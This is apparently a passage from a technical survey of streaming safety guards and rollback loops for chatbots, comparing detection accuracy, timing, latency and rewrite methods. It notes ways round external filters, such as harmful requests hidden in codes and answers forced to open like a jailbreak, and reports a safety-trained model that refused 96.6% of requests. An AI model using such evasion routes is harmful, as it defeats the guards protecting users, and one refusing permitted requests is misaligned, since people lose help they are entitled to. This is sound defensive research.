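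Retries can also damage good answers. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) studies flagged answers to reasoning questions, where a second attempt may replace a correct answer with a wrong one. If a share π of flags is right, a retry repairs a share R of the bad answers and spoils a share D of the good ones, then retrying improves the total only if

π × R > (1 − π) × D

In the earlier example, the service's guard flags 8 unsafe answers and 44 safe ones. If rewriting repairs 80% of the unsafe answers and spoils 10% of the safe ones, it repairs about six and spoils about four. If it spoils half of the safe ones, it spoils 22. The inequality gives harmful and awkward answers equal weight, but an operator may still accept 22 spoiled answers because a harmful answer can do far more damage than an awkward one.

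### Computational limits of external filters

All these methods start only when the guard flags something. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, in general, an outside filter can't always detect harm. Their proofs rely on standard kinds of cryptographic assumption, such as the existence of puzzles that nobody can solve without a certain amount of computing time.

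For prompts, they show that some models have harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can tell apart from innocent ones. Each of these prompts hides a request that the model has time to uncover but the filter does not. If a suitably robust watermarking method exists, letting the filter edit prompts doesn't always help either, because a hidden message can survive the edits.

The result for outputs applies even to filters that have more computing time than the model. For any model, there is a second model and a definition of harm under which the second model's outputs are harmful, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's outputs. The definition of harm can depend on information that is infeasible to extract from the text.

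These theorems prove that such models exist, but not that today's chatbots are among them. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their proofs may behave in contrived ways. The theorems don't give a miss rate for Qwen3Guard-Stream on ordinary traffic, where most harmful answers are dangerous because a person can read and use them, so a guard can read them too. The theorems matter more when a determined attacker gets a capable model to answer in a code that a small guard can't decipher. The rollback loop would then never start, however good its rewriting method is.

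Ball and colleagues conclude that safety has to come partly from inside the model. Their theorems are a reason not to rely on external filters for guarantees, but a filter that misses some attacks can still stop many others. The prompt theorem assumes that the filter lacks full access to the model's internals, so it doesn't cover guards such as Kelp that read the chatbot's activations, but those guards could still fail.

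## Tests on recorded prompts and responses

Most published results on streaming guards come from replay tests. Researchers take responses that a model wrote earlier, feed each one to the guard one token or sentence at a time, and note where the guard first raises an alarm. The recorded text stays the same after an alarm because the test software doesn't delete or rewrite anything.

Tests on recorded prompts and responses are a good way to compare guards, because every guard reads the same text and people can label that text in advance. But these tests measure only detection. If a guard fires at token 60, they can't show whether a rewrite from token 21 would have been safe, readable or useful to the user.

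### Blocking the prompt or checking the answer

The prompt check is the easier one to test, since the guard reads the whole message and gives one verdict. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives these F1 scores for Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B, the largest version:

| Prompt data set | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 85.7 | 75.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 87.5 | 84.4 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 74.0 | 80.3 |
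| ToxicChat | 75.3 | 80.1 |

Flagging the "controversial" prompts as well raises F1 by about ten points on Aegis, so the annotators must have considered many of them unsafe. On OpenAI's data, it lowers F1 by about six points, so most of the "controversial" prompts there must be labeled "safe".

The Qwen team suspects that the reversal comes from the split between "prevent-at-source" and "trust-but-verify" annotation. Two annotators can correctly understand a question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix and still label it differently. A prevent-at-source annotator flags it because the answer could help someone make a poisonous gas, while a trust-but-verify annotator lets it through because most people who ask it want to avoid an accident.

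Guards with only two labels show the same split. WildGuard-7B scores 89.4 on Aegis and 72.1 on OpenAI's data, while ShieldGemma-9B scores 70.3 and 82.1. The better guard depends on the policy, so a developer who tested them on only one of these data sets would get the ranking wrong for some operators.

The response data offer some support for this explanation. Switching modes changes Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B's F1 by up to ten points on prompts, but by no more than 1.5 points on any of the seven English response sets. Annotators seem to disagree less when they can read an answer instead of guessing what the model will do. This is still a hypothesis, and the prompt sets also differ in the kinds of question they contain.

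In a separate experiment, adding the middle label raised the scores of a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard-Gen, the full-text guard. Its score on Aegis rose from 86.1 without the label to 90.9 with it in strict mode, and its score on OpenAI's data rose from 70.2 without the label to 80.2 with it in loose mode.

The Qwen team reports an average of 88.3 for the 8B streaming guard across seven prompt sets, using whichever mode scored better on each set. With the mode fixed, Kavumba and colleagues calculate averages of 86.7 for strict and 85.5 for loose. The 88.3 figure is fair for an operator who knows which mode matches the service's policy, but the fixed-mode averages are a better guide for one who has to guess.

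A rollback loop makes it more practical to let borderline prompts through, because the software can still remove a harmful answer before the user reads it. However, the service must then rely on catching harmful responses, which may be harder than catching harmful prompts. On WildGuardTest, which contains many adversarial prompts, Lenin and colleagues found the adversarial prompts easy to flag but the harmful responses hard to catch. They report an F1 of 95.9 for their company's prompt guard and 71.9 for its response guard of the same size. For subjects where a single miss could be very serious, this favors blocking risky prompts, even though the service will then refuse some harmless questions.

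### Accuracy on responses

In most replay tests, a streamed response counts as flagged if the guard's rule fires at any point. By this measure, the Qwen team's streaming guard is slightly less accurate than its full-text guard. The English averages are 81.1 for streaming and 83.9 for full text at 8B, and 81.8 and 83.7 at 4B. The smaller streaming guard therefore did slightly better than the larger one.

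The loss varies a lot between data sets. At 8B, it is 5.9 points on SafeRLHF and 4.8 on XSTest, but less than one point on BeaverTails. The comparison also mixes two effects, because the streaming guard must classify the text before it is complete and also uses classification heads, while the full-text guard generates its verdict as text.

The next table shows F1 for four guards on six English response sets, with the Qwen guards in strict mode. The 8B StreamGuard is the forecasting guard from Kavumba and colleagues. HaloGuard 2.0 has 0.8 billion parameters.

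| Data set (share unsafe) | Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, full text | Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B | StreamGuard-8B | HaloGuard 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (50%) | 87.2 | 85.0 | 83.3 | 96.4 |
| SafeRLHF (55%) | 70.5 | 64.6 | 69.2 | 81.7 |
| BeaverTails (57%) | 86.6 | 85.9 | 86.6 | 83.0 |
| XSTest (17%) | 92.1 | 87.5 | 89.9 | 85.4 |
| Aegis 2.0 (48%) | 86.1 | 82.6 | 84.5 | 83.5 |
| WildGuardTest (17%) | 78.9 | 77.0 | 77.8 | 71.9 |
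| Average | 83.6 | 80.4 | 81.9 | 83.6 |

These averages are less informative than they look. If 55% of the SafeRLHF responses are unsafe, a guard that flagged every response would score about 71 on that set, higher than three of the four guards. Unsafe responses are also far more common in all six sets than in ordinary traffic, so precision would be much lower in a live service.

HaloGuard 2.0 matches the full-text guard's average score with about a tenth of the parameters. Its lead over the other streaming guards comes from HarmBench and SafeRLHF, but Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B scores 3 to 4.5 points higher on BeaverTails, XSTest and WildGuardTest. Across all six test sets, HaloGuard misses 19.5% of harmful responses and flags 14.3% of safe ones. On WildGuardTest alone, it misses 30% of harmful responses.

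The test sets also influenced HaloGuard's training. Lenin and colleagues sorted an early version's mistakes, including those on these six benchmarks, into types and generated 106,043 new training responses to correct them. They screened out copies and near-copies of the test responses, but HaloGuard's training still drew on mistakes from these tests, an advantage the other guards lacked. The average rose from 72.8 to 83.6 between the two versions. It was still 83.3 when the team chose the alarm thresholds on separate halves of the benchmarks, but that check doesn't measure how much the benchmarks influenced the corrective data.

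The same examination suggests that a difference of one or two points means little. Of 3,107 apparent errors by an intermediate version of the guard, the team attributed 19.4% to wrong labels in the benchmarks and 18.1% to differences between the benchmark's policy and its own, with some errors in both groups. The team judged the errors by its own rules, so another developer might attribute more of them to the guard.

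Fang and colleagues report a higher average F1 for *NExT-Guard*, which reads features inside a full-text guard, than for Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B. The averages are 84.3 against 75.7 on three response sets and 90.8 against 84.0 on three prompt sets. The scores they give for the Qwen guard are all within 1.5 points of its published loose-mode scores. With its published strict-mode scores, the Qwen guard would average 90.3 on prompts, which would remove most of the gap there. On responses, NExT-Guard's whole advantage comes from SafeRLHF, where it scores 88.8. On BeaverTails, it scores 81.2 and the Qwen guard scores 84.2.

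The Streaming Content Monitor has the highest scores. Li and colleagues report that its 7-billion-parameter (7B) version reached a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for harmful and benign responses) of 97.5. They tested it on a held-out tenth of FineHarm, their own data set, so the test responses came from the same sources as the training responses. When Fang and colleagues ran the 7B monitor on other data sets, its F1 for unsafe responses averaged 74.5, compared with 97.2 on FineHarm.

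Li and colleagues' main comparison is more useful than the absolute score because all the guards had the same training data. They trained ordinary classifiers on complete responses, then ran them on every prefix. A 1.5-billion-parameter classifier's macro F1 fell from 98.2 on complete text to 87.8 on prefixes, while the monitor of the same size scored 97.9. The 7-billion-parameter classifier fell to 78.6, mainly because it raised false alarms on about 37% of benign responses. A guard trained only on complete text can therefore interrupt far too often when run on partial responses.

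### How soon the guards fire

For its timing test, the Qwen team used 813 responses where annotators had marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence. The team dropped responses the annotators disagreed on, which probably removed many of the hardest cases. The guard's first flag fell inside the marked sentence in about 86% of the rest. A flag in the right sentence will usually come soon enough for CARE's 40-token buffer, unless the sentence is long.

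The guard was much slower to catch unsafe content when responses included the model's reasoning, the rough working that some models write before their answer. It caught the unsafe content within 128 tokens in only 66.8% of 569 such responses. The Qwen team attributes this to the reasoning's informal, unstructured style. A service that displays the reasoning would need a buffer several times longer than CARE's, and even 128 tokens would be too short in about a third of cases.

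Kavumba and colleagues replayed the same 813 responses but counted a flag as on time if it came at or before the end of the marked sentence. This rule also accepts flags in earlier sentences, which may be why their figure for Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B is 89.9% instead of 86%.

| Guard | On time | Late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard-8B | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B, strict | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |
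| Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B, strict | 91.0% | 2.7% | 6.3% |

StreamGuard was on time for about 22 more responses than the 8B Qwen guard and about 13 more than the 4B one. This is a small advantage. The test also gives little information about forecasting, because the marked sentence comes first in 91% of the responses, which leaves almost no harmless opening from which to forecast the harm.

All 813 responses are unsafe, so a guard could get a perfect score by flagging every response immediately. Kavumba and colleagues therefore measured false alarms on XSTest, whose safe responses share many words with harmful requests. StreamGuard-8B flagged 4.5% of these safe responses and Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B flagged 4.6%, or about 17 each, so StreamGuard's better timing at this size did not come from flagging more responses in general.

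The team also varied how it combined the scores of the sampled continuations into training targets. Using the highest score instead of the average raised the on-time share to 95.1%, but it also raised false alarms on XSTest to 6.8%. Using the lowest score cut false alarms to 4.1% and the on-time share to 82.5%. Developers can therefore get earlier alarms by accepting more false ones, so timing results mean little without the false-alarm rate.

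A guard can also flag a response early because it is judging the prompt instead of the response. Lenin and colleagues built 332 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, but one turns harmful partway through and the other stays safe. The first version of HaloGuard 2.0 flagged only the harmful response in 13.9% of pairs, both responses in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe response. A guard that judged the responses would occasionally make that mistake, so the team concluded that this one was judging the prompt. On the harmful responses, its median first alarm came 40 tokens before the harmful content began.

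On a test like the 813 responses, where the harm nearly always starts immediately, this fault would look like fast detection. It also had little effect on ordinary accuracy scores. An early set of corrective training data raised the share of correctly handled pairs from 13.9% to 88%, but raised the average F1 on the six benchmarks by only 0.16 points.

The released HaloGuard is an average of the original and corrected guards' weights. In an earlier round of training, an equal average caught 47.6% of the onsets and had an F1 of 81.0, while the corrected guard alone caught 72.6% but had an F1 of 76.3. The corrected guard might be the better choice for a rollback loop, where a late alarm lets harmful text reach the screen.

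Fang and colleagues argue that guards trained on token labels generally fire too early. Annotators marked every token with explicitly risky content in 300 responses where the unsafe words were easy to locate. The team then plotted where each guard first fired, as a fraction of the response's length. NExT-Guard's curve closely followed the curve for where the marked content began. Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B and the Streaming Content Monitor first fired near the beginning of responses much more often than marked content began there.

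The curves, however, describe the responses as a group, so a guard that fired too early on half of them and too late on the other half could still match the annotators' curve. An operator would need the lag for each response to size a buffer. Choosing responses with obvious unsafe words also favours a method that looks for distinctive features, but real harm is often spread over a passage.

Li and colleagues instead measure timing as a share of the full response. Their monitor stopped harmful responses after 18% of the text on average, and stopped more than 80% of them within the first 30%. The harmful responses in FineHarm average about 415 words, so 18% is about 75 words. That would be quick if the harm began at word 70 and slow if it began at word 5. An operator can use the figure to estimate how much generation the monitor saves, but not how much harmful text a user would see.

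### Tokens or sentences

Yu and colleagues object to token-level guards, arguing that a single token carries too little meaning, that verdicts on fragments are unstable and lead to false alarms, and that checking every token takes too many calls. They compared SentGuard, which checks at sentence boundaries, with several other guards on five data sets. On average, SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe responses within the first two sentences and flagged 7.41% of safe responses at some point. Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B averaged about 70% and 9.3% on the same two measures.

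| Data set | SentGuard: caught in two sentences | Qwen3Guard-Stream: caught in two sentences | SentGuard: false alarms | Qwen3Guard-Stream: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 83.5% | 76.6% | 7.9% | 10.8% |
| Safe-RLHF | 98.3% | 92.0% | 15.2% | 15.3% |
| XSTest | 92.3% | 89.7% | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| WildGuardTest | 88.7% | 52.8% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| StreamSafe | 89.8% | 36.9% | 4.8% | 12.6% |

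The table supports the claim about early detection better than the claim about instability. The token-level guard had slightly fewer false alarms on XSTest and WildGuardTest, and almost the same number on Safe-RLHF. It did worst relative to SentGuard on StreamSafe, which Yu and colleagues built along with SentGuard's training data. StreamSafe's responses include reasoning text, which Qwen3Guard-Stream also handled poorly in its own developers' test.

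The two-sentence test counts from the start of the response, so if an answer turns harmful in its fifth sentence, a guard that waits for the harm will fail, while one that reacts to the prompt may pass. On StreamSafe, Qwen3Guard-Stream had caught 90.9% of the unsafe responses by the sixth sentence, so part of its low score comes from late alarms rather than misses. On WildGuardTest it had caught only 67.3% by then, which is a real weakness.

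Training on partial responses seems to matter more than the checking schedule. With the same schedule, SentGuard caught 61.3% of WildGuardTest's unsafe responses within two sentences when Yu and colleagues trained it only on complete responses, and 88.7% when they added partial ones. They also ran Qwen3Guard-Gen, the full-text guard, at sentence boundaries, and it wrongly flagged 45.4% of the safe StreamSafe responses. The token-level Qwen guard, which was trained on partial text, wrongly flagged 12.6%.

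Checking whole sentences did not prevent false alarms in a later guard either. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, July 2026) presents ResponseGuard, a 2-billion-parameter guard that can also read images. When Na replayed answers to it sentence by sentence, ResponseGuard stopped 95.0% of the harmful answers before they finished, at a median point 7% of the way through, and withheld 87.7% of the harmful text. But it also interrupted 28.5% of the benign answers.

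At those rates, a service where 10 of every 1,000 answers are harmful would correctly interrupt nine or ten of them and wrongly interrupt about 282 harmless ones. The real number of false alarms should be lower, because ordinary questions are less sensitive than those in safety benchmarks. Na chose the threshold to intercept harmful answers early, and raising it from 0.50 to 0.56 lowered the share caught only slightly, to 94.3%.

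These tests lead to contradictory descriptions of the same guard. An invented example shows how this can happen. Someone asks how to get into a neighbour's house, and the model answers:

> Sure, I can help with that. Most people never notice a loose back window, so start by lifting the frame.

Suppose a guard first fires at the word "window". The table shows how each test would treat that alarm.

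| Test | When an alarm counts as good | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen team | It falls inside the first unsafe sentence | Correct |
| Kavumba and colleagues | It comes by the end of that sentence | On time |
| Fang and colleagues | It is close to the first explicitly unsafe token | Early, if that token is "lifting" |
| Yu and colleagues | It comes within the first two "sentences" | Late |

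The alarm is late in the last test because SentGuard's software ends a "sentence" at every comma. "Sure," is therefore the first sentence, and the window appears in the third.

The trigger rules differ too. The Qwen team and Kavumba and colleagues require two flagged tokens in a row, while SentGuard classifies the text once per sentence. The Streaming Content Monitor counts flagged tokens anywhere in the response and stops once the total reaches a set number. When Li and colleagues raised that number from one to ten, precision rose from about 84% to 98% and recall fell from about 99% to 91%. Because the rule alone can change results this much, differences between guards' scores partly reflect their trigger rules.

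Each team also tested its own system, usually with a measure that suited the system's purpose, and found that its own system did best overall. None of these tests varies only the checking schedule while keeping the guard and its training data the same. So far, there is strong evidence that guards need training on partial text, but only weak evidence that checking by sentence works better than checking by token. In a rollback loop, an alarm a few tokens early does little damage, so early alarms are a problem mainly when the same tendency leads the guard to flag safe answers.

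### Guards that learned from each other

Many of these guards depend on Qwen models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent systems. Qwen models supplied most of the labels for Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard-8B scored the continuations used to train StreamGuard, and NExT-Guard reads the internal features of Qwen3Guard-Gen. SentGuard and HaloGuard 2.0 both started from general Qwen language models. If Qwen's models tend to miss some kind of harm, several of these guards may miss it too.

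The same concern applies to some of the test labels. A language model labelled the sentences in FineHarm, and Li and colleagues kept only the responses whose sentence labels agreed with the label of the whole response. This removes contradictions, but probably also many ambiguous responses. HaloGuard's paired test responses came from the same process as its corrective training data, so Lenin and colleagues warn that the test favours guards trained on that data.

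The timing labels for the 813 responses came from people, which makes them more independent, and the Qwen team has published them.

### Speed

In Kavumba and colleagues' tests, a decision took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds, depending on the guard. The slowest guard took 97% of the time that Llama 3 8B needs to generate a token, so it only just kept up. It took less than 10% of the time that Llama 3 70B needs.

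HaloGuard's reported time of 0.37 milliseconds per token is an average across a batch. Lenin and colleagues ran the guard on 64 responses at once, and each step took 23.7 milliseconds, which comes to 0.37 milliseconds per response. Each token still waits the full 23.7 milliseconds to be checked, so the guard can check about 42 tokens per second in each response. A chatbot that generates 60 tokens per second would produce them faster than the guard could check them, unless the software passes several tokens to the guard at a time. The team expects that a standard optimisation it did not apply would make checking single responses much faster.

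Guards that reason before they decide are far too slow for streaming checks. Na timed a 3-billion-parameter guard that writes an explanation before its verdict. Each check took about 10 seconds on one GPU, in which time a chatbot could write a 600-token answer. ResponseGuard took 68 milliseconds and was slightly more accurate on responses, with an average F1 of 77.3 against 76.6.

Yu and colleagues simulated the delay that SentGuard adds to an average test response, which has 160 tokens in 16 short sentences. One check takes 36 milliseconds. If the chatbot pauses for every check, the total delay is 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds. If the chatbot generates the next sentence during the check, only the last check adds delay, for a total of 36 milliseconds.

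This works as long as a check takes less time than generating a sentence. At 160 tokens per second, a ten-token sentence takes 62.5 milliseconds, so the check finishes first. At 320 tokens per second, the sentence takes about 31 milliseconds, and the total delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds. The simulation uses the average time for a check, so it ignores the queues that can form on a busy server.

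At 6 tokens per second, reading a ten-token sentence takes about 1.7 seconds, so few readers would notice a 36-millisecond pause before the next one. The extra half-second matters more for a program that must wait for the complete answer.

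## Experiments with the complete loop

To find out what a model writes after a rollback, researchers have to run the whole loop on a live model and judge the finished answers. Hu and colleagues did this for CARE, and the Qwen team later repeated the experiment with its own streaming guard.

### CARE's main results

Hu and colleagues ran CARE on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using prompts from BeaverTails, with a 40-token buffer and up to five rewrites. The HarmBench classifier, a 13-billion-parameter guard, classified each finished answer as harmful or not. GPT-4o scored quality by comparing each answer with one it had written for the same prompt. A score of 50 means GPT-4o rated the two sets of answers about equally.

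| Method used after a rollback | Harmful answers | Quality | Wait tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no loop) | 12.28% | – | – |
| Plain resampling | 10.06% | 58.34 | 66.15 |
| Reward-guided decoding | 6.59% | 56.20 | 61.06 |
| Contrastive decoding, full strength | 4.57% | 49.63 | 57.71 |
| Introspection | 4.53% | 55.95 | 57.06 |

Plain resampling removed only 18% of the harmful answers, even with five attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance would be about 4%. One reason may be that the sampling settings restricted the model to its most likely tokens, so a second draft was often similar to the first. Most of the retries also went to answers that stayed harmful. The wait tokens imply an average of 0.65 rollbacks per answer. If the answers that stayed harmful each used all five attempts, they account for about three-quarters of the rollbacks.

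Introspection removed 63% of the harmful answers and lowered quality by 2.4 points compared with resampling. It reduced harm only negligibly more than contrastive decoding did, but its answers were clearly better.

The results for contrastive decoding are the best evidence for intervening only after an alarm. When Hu and colleagues applied it at full strength to every token, quality fell to 0.01, and 6.55% of the answers were still harmful. Using it only after a rollback gave better results on both measures. The gap is large partly because the always-on version does worst at full strength. For reward-guided decoding, intervening only after a rollback instead of at every token raised quality from 53.12 to 56.20 and cut harmful answers from 11.59% to 6.59%.

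However, the harm figures have a serious problem. The HarmBench classifier was also the guard inside the loop, so harm that it tends to miss counts as safe in both the loop and the evaluation. The 4.53% therefore mainly measures how often introspection failed to produce an answer that passed the guard, and the true share of harmful answers could be higher. The classifier's instructions also exclude vague or very short instances of harm, so an answer with a small amount of harmful content could still pass.

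This overlap should have favoured reward-guided decoding most, since that method uses the same guard's score to choose each token. It still left more harmful answers than introspection, perhaps because often none of its ten candidate tokens could begin a refusal.

### Which part of the introspection prompt matters

Hu and colleagues tested the two parts of the introspection prompt separately: the instruction to criticise the draft and the apology that opens the criticism.

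| Prompt | Harmful answers | Quality | Wait tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part (plain resampling) | 10.06% | 58.34 | 66.15 |
| Opening words only | 6.09% | 55.24 | 54.24 |
| Instruction to criticise only | 5.79% | 54.72 | 58.26 |
| Both | 4.53% | 55.95 | 57.06 |

The opening words alone gave most of the benefit. They need no separate criticism and led to the fewest wait tokens, so a developer with little computing power could reasonably use only them. The exact wording seems unimportant. When the team replaced the apology with "wait", 4.44% of answers were harmful and quality was 54.72. That version would also read less strangely after a false alarm.

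The team also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, for the step in which the model writes the criticism. A moderately high temperature of 1.1 gave the fewest harmful answers and the shortest wait. Much higher temperatures gave worse results.

### One rewrite or several

Hu and colleagues compared the full loop with a single-intervention variant, which rolls back once, steers the rest of the answer and stops checking. They ran the comparison using contrastive decoding at several strengths.

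| Strength α | Harmful: full loop | Harmful: single intervention | Quality: full loop | Quality: single intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.06% | 10.72% | 58.34 | 57.44 |
| 0.5 | 9.17% | 9.53% | 57.70 | 57.78 |
| 0.75 | 7.32% | 9.57% | 54.53 | 51.02 |
| 1 | 4.57% | 3.54% | 49.63 | 45.41 |

At α = 0 there is no steering, so the first row compares a single resampling with up to five. A single resampling lowered the harmful share from 12.28% to 10.72%. Allowing up to four more, along with all the later checks, lowered it by only another 0.66 points.

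At full strength, the single-intervention variant left fewer harmful answers than the full loop. Hu and colleagues suggest that one strong, lasting intervention may be more robust than repeated short ones. Another explanation is that many of the flagged answers were probably nonsense, which a harm classifier would accept as harmless. Full-strength contrastive decoding ruins text when it runs for a whole answer, and this variant runs it for the rest of every flagged answer. Average quality stayed at 45.41 because the guard never flagged most answers.

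The variant averaged 39.9 wait tokens, which is no more than the initial buffer.

### A longer buffer or more retries

Hu and colleagues also compared two ways to use a longer delay. In one series they lengthened the buffer and allowed a single retry, and in the other they kept the buffer fixed and allowed more retries. With more retries, the share of harmful answers stopped falling at about 4.5%. With longer buffers it kept falling, to about 1% at 120 wait tokens. Quality fell gradually in both series.

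This agrees with the theory, since a longer rollback can remove the sentence that made a harmful continuation likely. But the paper describes the experiment in two ways. In the text, both series started from a 40-token buffer with one retry. In the caption of the results figure, the retry series used a 20-token buffer with 1 to 28 retries, while the buffer series ran from 20 to 60 tokens.

If the caption is right, the retries had to fit in a 20-token buffer. The apology alone takes up about a third of that, which leaves little room to change direction. The test would then show that 20 tokens are too few, but it would be weaker evidence on whether an operator with a 40-token buffer should lengthen it.

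The average of 120 wait tokens is also hard to explain. With a 60-token buffer and one retry, CARE's formula gives that average only if the software rolls back every answer, yet the guard flagged just 12% of answers as harmful without the loop. The average could be that high if each newly flagged passage gets its own retry, but it is unclear from the paper whether this happens. The experiment suggests that a longer buffer is worth trying first, but the 1% figure is too uncertain for an operator to plan around.

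### Qwen3Guard-Stream inside CARE

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* replaces CARE's guard with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream and uses Qwen3-4B as the chatbot. It keeps the 40-token buffer and the five attempts. The prompts come from WildJailbreak, a data set of harmful requests, many of them jailbreaks. Two models judge the finished answers: Qwen3-235B, a much larger Qwen model, and WildGuard, a guard from other researchers.

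The same report describes using reinforcement learning to make Qwen3-4B safer. In this method, a model generates answers and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. Qwen3Guard-Gen, the full-text guard, supplied the safety ratings.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Safe answers (Qwen3-235B) | Safe answers (WildGuard) | Wait tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning: original | 47.5% | 64.7% | – |
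| Without reasoning: in CARE | 85.7% | 95.7% | 70.1 |
| Without reasoning: safety-trained | 86.5% | 98.1% | – |
| With reasoning: original | 43.8% | 59.0% | – |
| With reasoning: in CARE | 72.0% | 88.9% | 101.0 |
| With reasoning: safety-trained | 83.4% | 97.4% | – |

This is stronger evidence than Hu and colleagues' experiment because neither judge was the guard in the loop. One judge, Qwen3-235B, is still related to the guard and helped label its training data, so the two may share blind spots. If that had inflated the result, the improvement should have been smaller under WildGuard, but it was larger. Without reasoning, the loop removed 88% of the unsafe answers according to WildGuard and 73% according to Qwen3-235B. The relationship therefore doesn't seem to explain the result. The two judges' ratings of the original model differ by 17 points, so the absolute safety rates depend heavily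 on which judge an operator trusts.

The loop worked less well when the model wrote out its reasoning first. Qwen3-235B still classified 28% of those answers as unsafe, probably because the guard often detected harm in reasoning too late for a 40-token buffer, as the replay tests showed. The Qwen team notes that longer outputs contain more opportunities for violations, which helps explain the higher number of wait tokens.

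The wait tokens can also be used to estimate roughly why some answers stayed unsafe. If the Qwen team used CARE's formula, 70.1 wait tokens mean 0.75 rollbacks per answer. Without reasoning, the share of safe answers rose by 38 points, and each of those improved answers needed at least one rollback. That leaves at most 0.37 rollbacks per answer, so at most about 7% of answers could have used up all five attempts. But Qwen3-235B judged 14.3% of answers unsafe, so at least about half of these must have passed the guard, and more attempts would not have helped with them.

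In the report, the loop also improved quality, from 50.0 to 66.4 without reasoning and from 58.1 to 67.8 with it. The loop has no obvious way to make a 4-billion-parameter model write better. If the quality test used the same mostly harmful prompts, the judge probably preferred a polite refusal to dangerous instructions. Hu and colleagues found that introspection slightly reduced quality on BeaverTails, where most answers needed no intervention.

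### Safety training as an alternative

Without reasoning, safety training and the loop gave nearly the same safety rate. With reasoning, the rate was 11 points higher for training, according to Qwen3-235B. Training also adds no delay, since the trained model needs no buffer, guard or rewrites.

The comparison favours training in one respect, because the team trained and tested the model on different prompts from the same collection, WildJailbreak. The trained model's advantage might shrink against an unfamiliar kind of attack. The loop needs no retraining, so an operator can add it to a model that someone else trained or change the guard when the policy changes.

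The training experiment also shows that a model can get a high safety rate by refusing most requests. In the first version, the team rewarded only safety, and the model reached 99.7% according to Qwen3-235B by refusing 96.6% of requests. After the team added a reward for helpfulness and a penalty for refusing, safety fell to 86.5%, but refusals fell to 5.3%, below the original model's 12.9%. The report gives no refusal rate for CARE, so it's unclear how much of the 85.7% came from refusals rather than useful answers.

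Training also lowered some test scores slightly. With reasoning, scores fell from 55.9 to 51.2 on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and from 65.6 to 63.5 on a mathematics test.

The two methods can be combined, though the report does not test this. A safety-trained model inside the loop would produce fewer unsafe drafts, and the guard could catch some of the rest. With fewer unsafe drafts to catch, a larger share of the loop's interventions would probably be false alarms. The same applies to commercial chatbots, which presumably start from a much higher safety rate than Qwen3-4B's 47.5% on these prompts.

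### Changing direction without deleting text

Some systems intervene during generation but leave the earlier text in place. *Safeguarding Large Language Models in Real-time with Tunable Safety-Performance Trade-offs* (Fonseca, Bell and Stoyanovich, 2025) presents SafeNudge, in which a small classifier reads the chatbot's hidden state at each token. When the classifier detects harm, the software replaces the latest token with a message hidden from the user, in which the model apologises for nearly giving an unsafe response and promises a very safe one. The software then repeats the last few visible words, so the model continues from them and the user sees no break.

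In one example, the model had started to describe a website that spreads conspiracy theories. After the nudge, it described a site that debunks them. The text reads more smoothly than with CARE's introspection because the apology stays hidden from the user.

The researchers tested SafeNudge on 260 harmful prompts and forced each answer to begin with words such as "Sure, here is a", to imitate a successful jailbreak. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share of unsafe answers fell from 55.4% to 25.0%. For an uncensored version of the same model, it fell only from 82.7% to 72.3%. The nudge relies on the model's safety training, so it can't do much for a model that has lost that training. Introspection probably has the same weakness, because it also relies on the model to correct itself.

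TRACE, from Garg and colleagues, edits the model's activations. It first learns 800 recurring activation patterns, called concepts, and measures how often each one appears in harmful responses. At every new token, it finds the concept closest to the current activation. If that concept is mostly associated with harm, TRACE turns the activation part of the way towards a similar harmless concept. This edit affects the next token and happens even if TRACE's own risk detector has not fired.

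The team tested TRACE on three models, with prompts from two data sets. In the table, "harmful" refers to prompts that originally led to harmful answers, and "refusals" to prompts that originally led to safe ones. The last column shows how many of 200 safe answers from a separate validation sample passed a basic check of text quality before the edits but failed it afterward.

| Model and data set | Harmful answers, before → after | Refusals, before → after | Safe answers damaged |
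|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, WildGuard | 87.3% → 30.6% | 24.8% → 25.4% | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B, S-Eval | 63.4% → 6.2% | 55.7% → 55.5% | 13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, WildGuard | 85.4% → 59.2% | 30.7% → 31.3% | 16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, S-Eval | 76.6% → 11.0% | 84.8% → 85.6% | 19 |
| InternLM3-8B, WildGuard | 84.1% → 43.5% | 23.3% → 23.4% | 26 |
| InternLM3-8B, S-Eval | 79.5% → 24.9% | 50.2% → 51.4% | 13 |

The refusal rates hardly changed. By contrast, a simpler method that pushes every activation in a "refusal direction" eliminated harmful answers but made the models refuse more than 92% of the safe prompts.

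The last column shows that between 5.5% and 13% of the safe answers became noticeably worse without turning into refusals. Three of the six settings missed one of the quality limits the team had set in advance. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that part of the fall in harmful answers may come from degraded text. With Qwen3-8B on the WildGuard prompts, TRACE edited about 63% of the tokens in answers to harmful prompts and 11% of those in answers to safe ones.

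*SafeRI* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that also read images. When a detector's score passes a threshold, SafeRI switches on a small safety adapter for the next K tokens. Each new alarm restarts the count, so the adapter switches off only after K tokens without an alarm. This schedule lies between CARE's full loop, which steers one buffer at a time, and the single-intervention variant, which never stops steering.

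All three systems can run without a buffer, but the user will then have already seen the words that caused the alarm. An operator could add a short buffer and a rollback, and use the nudge or the edit for the rewrite.

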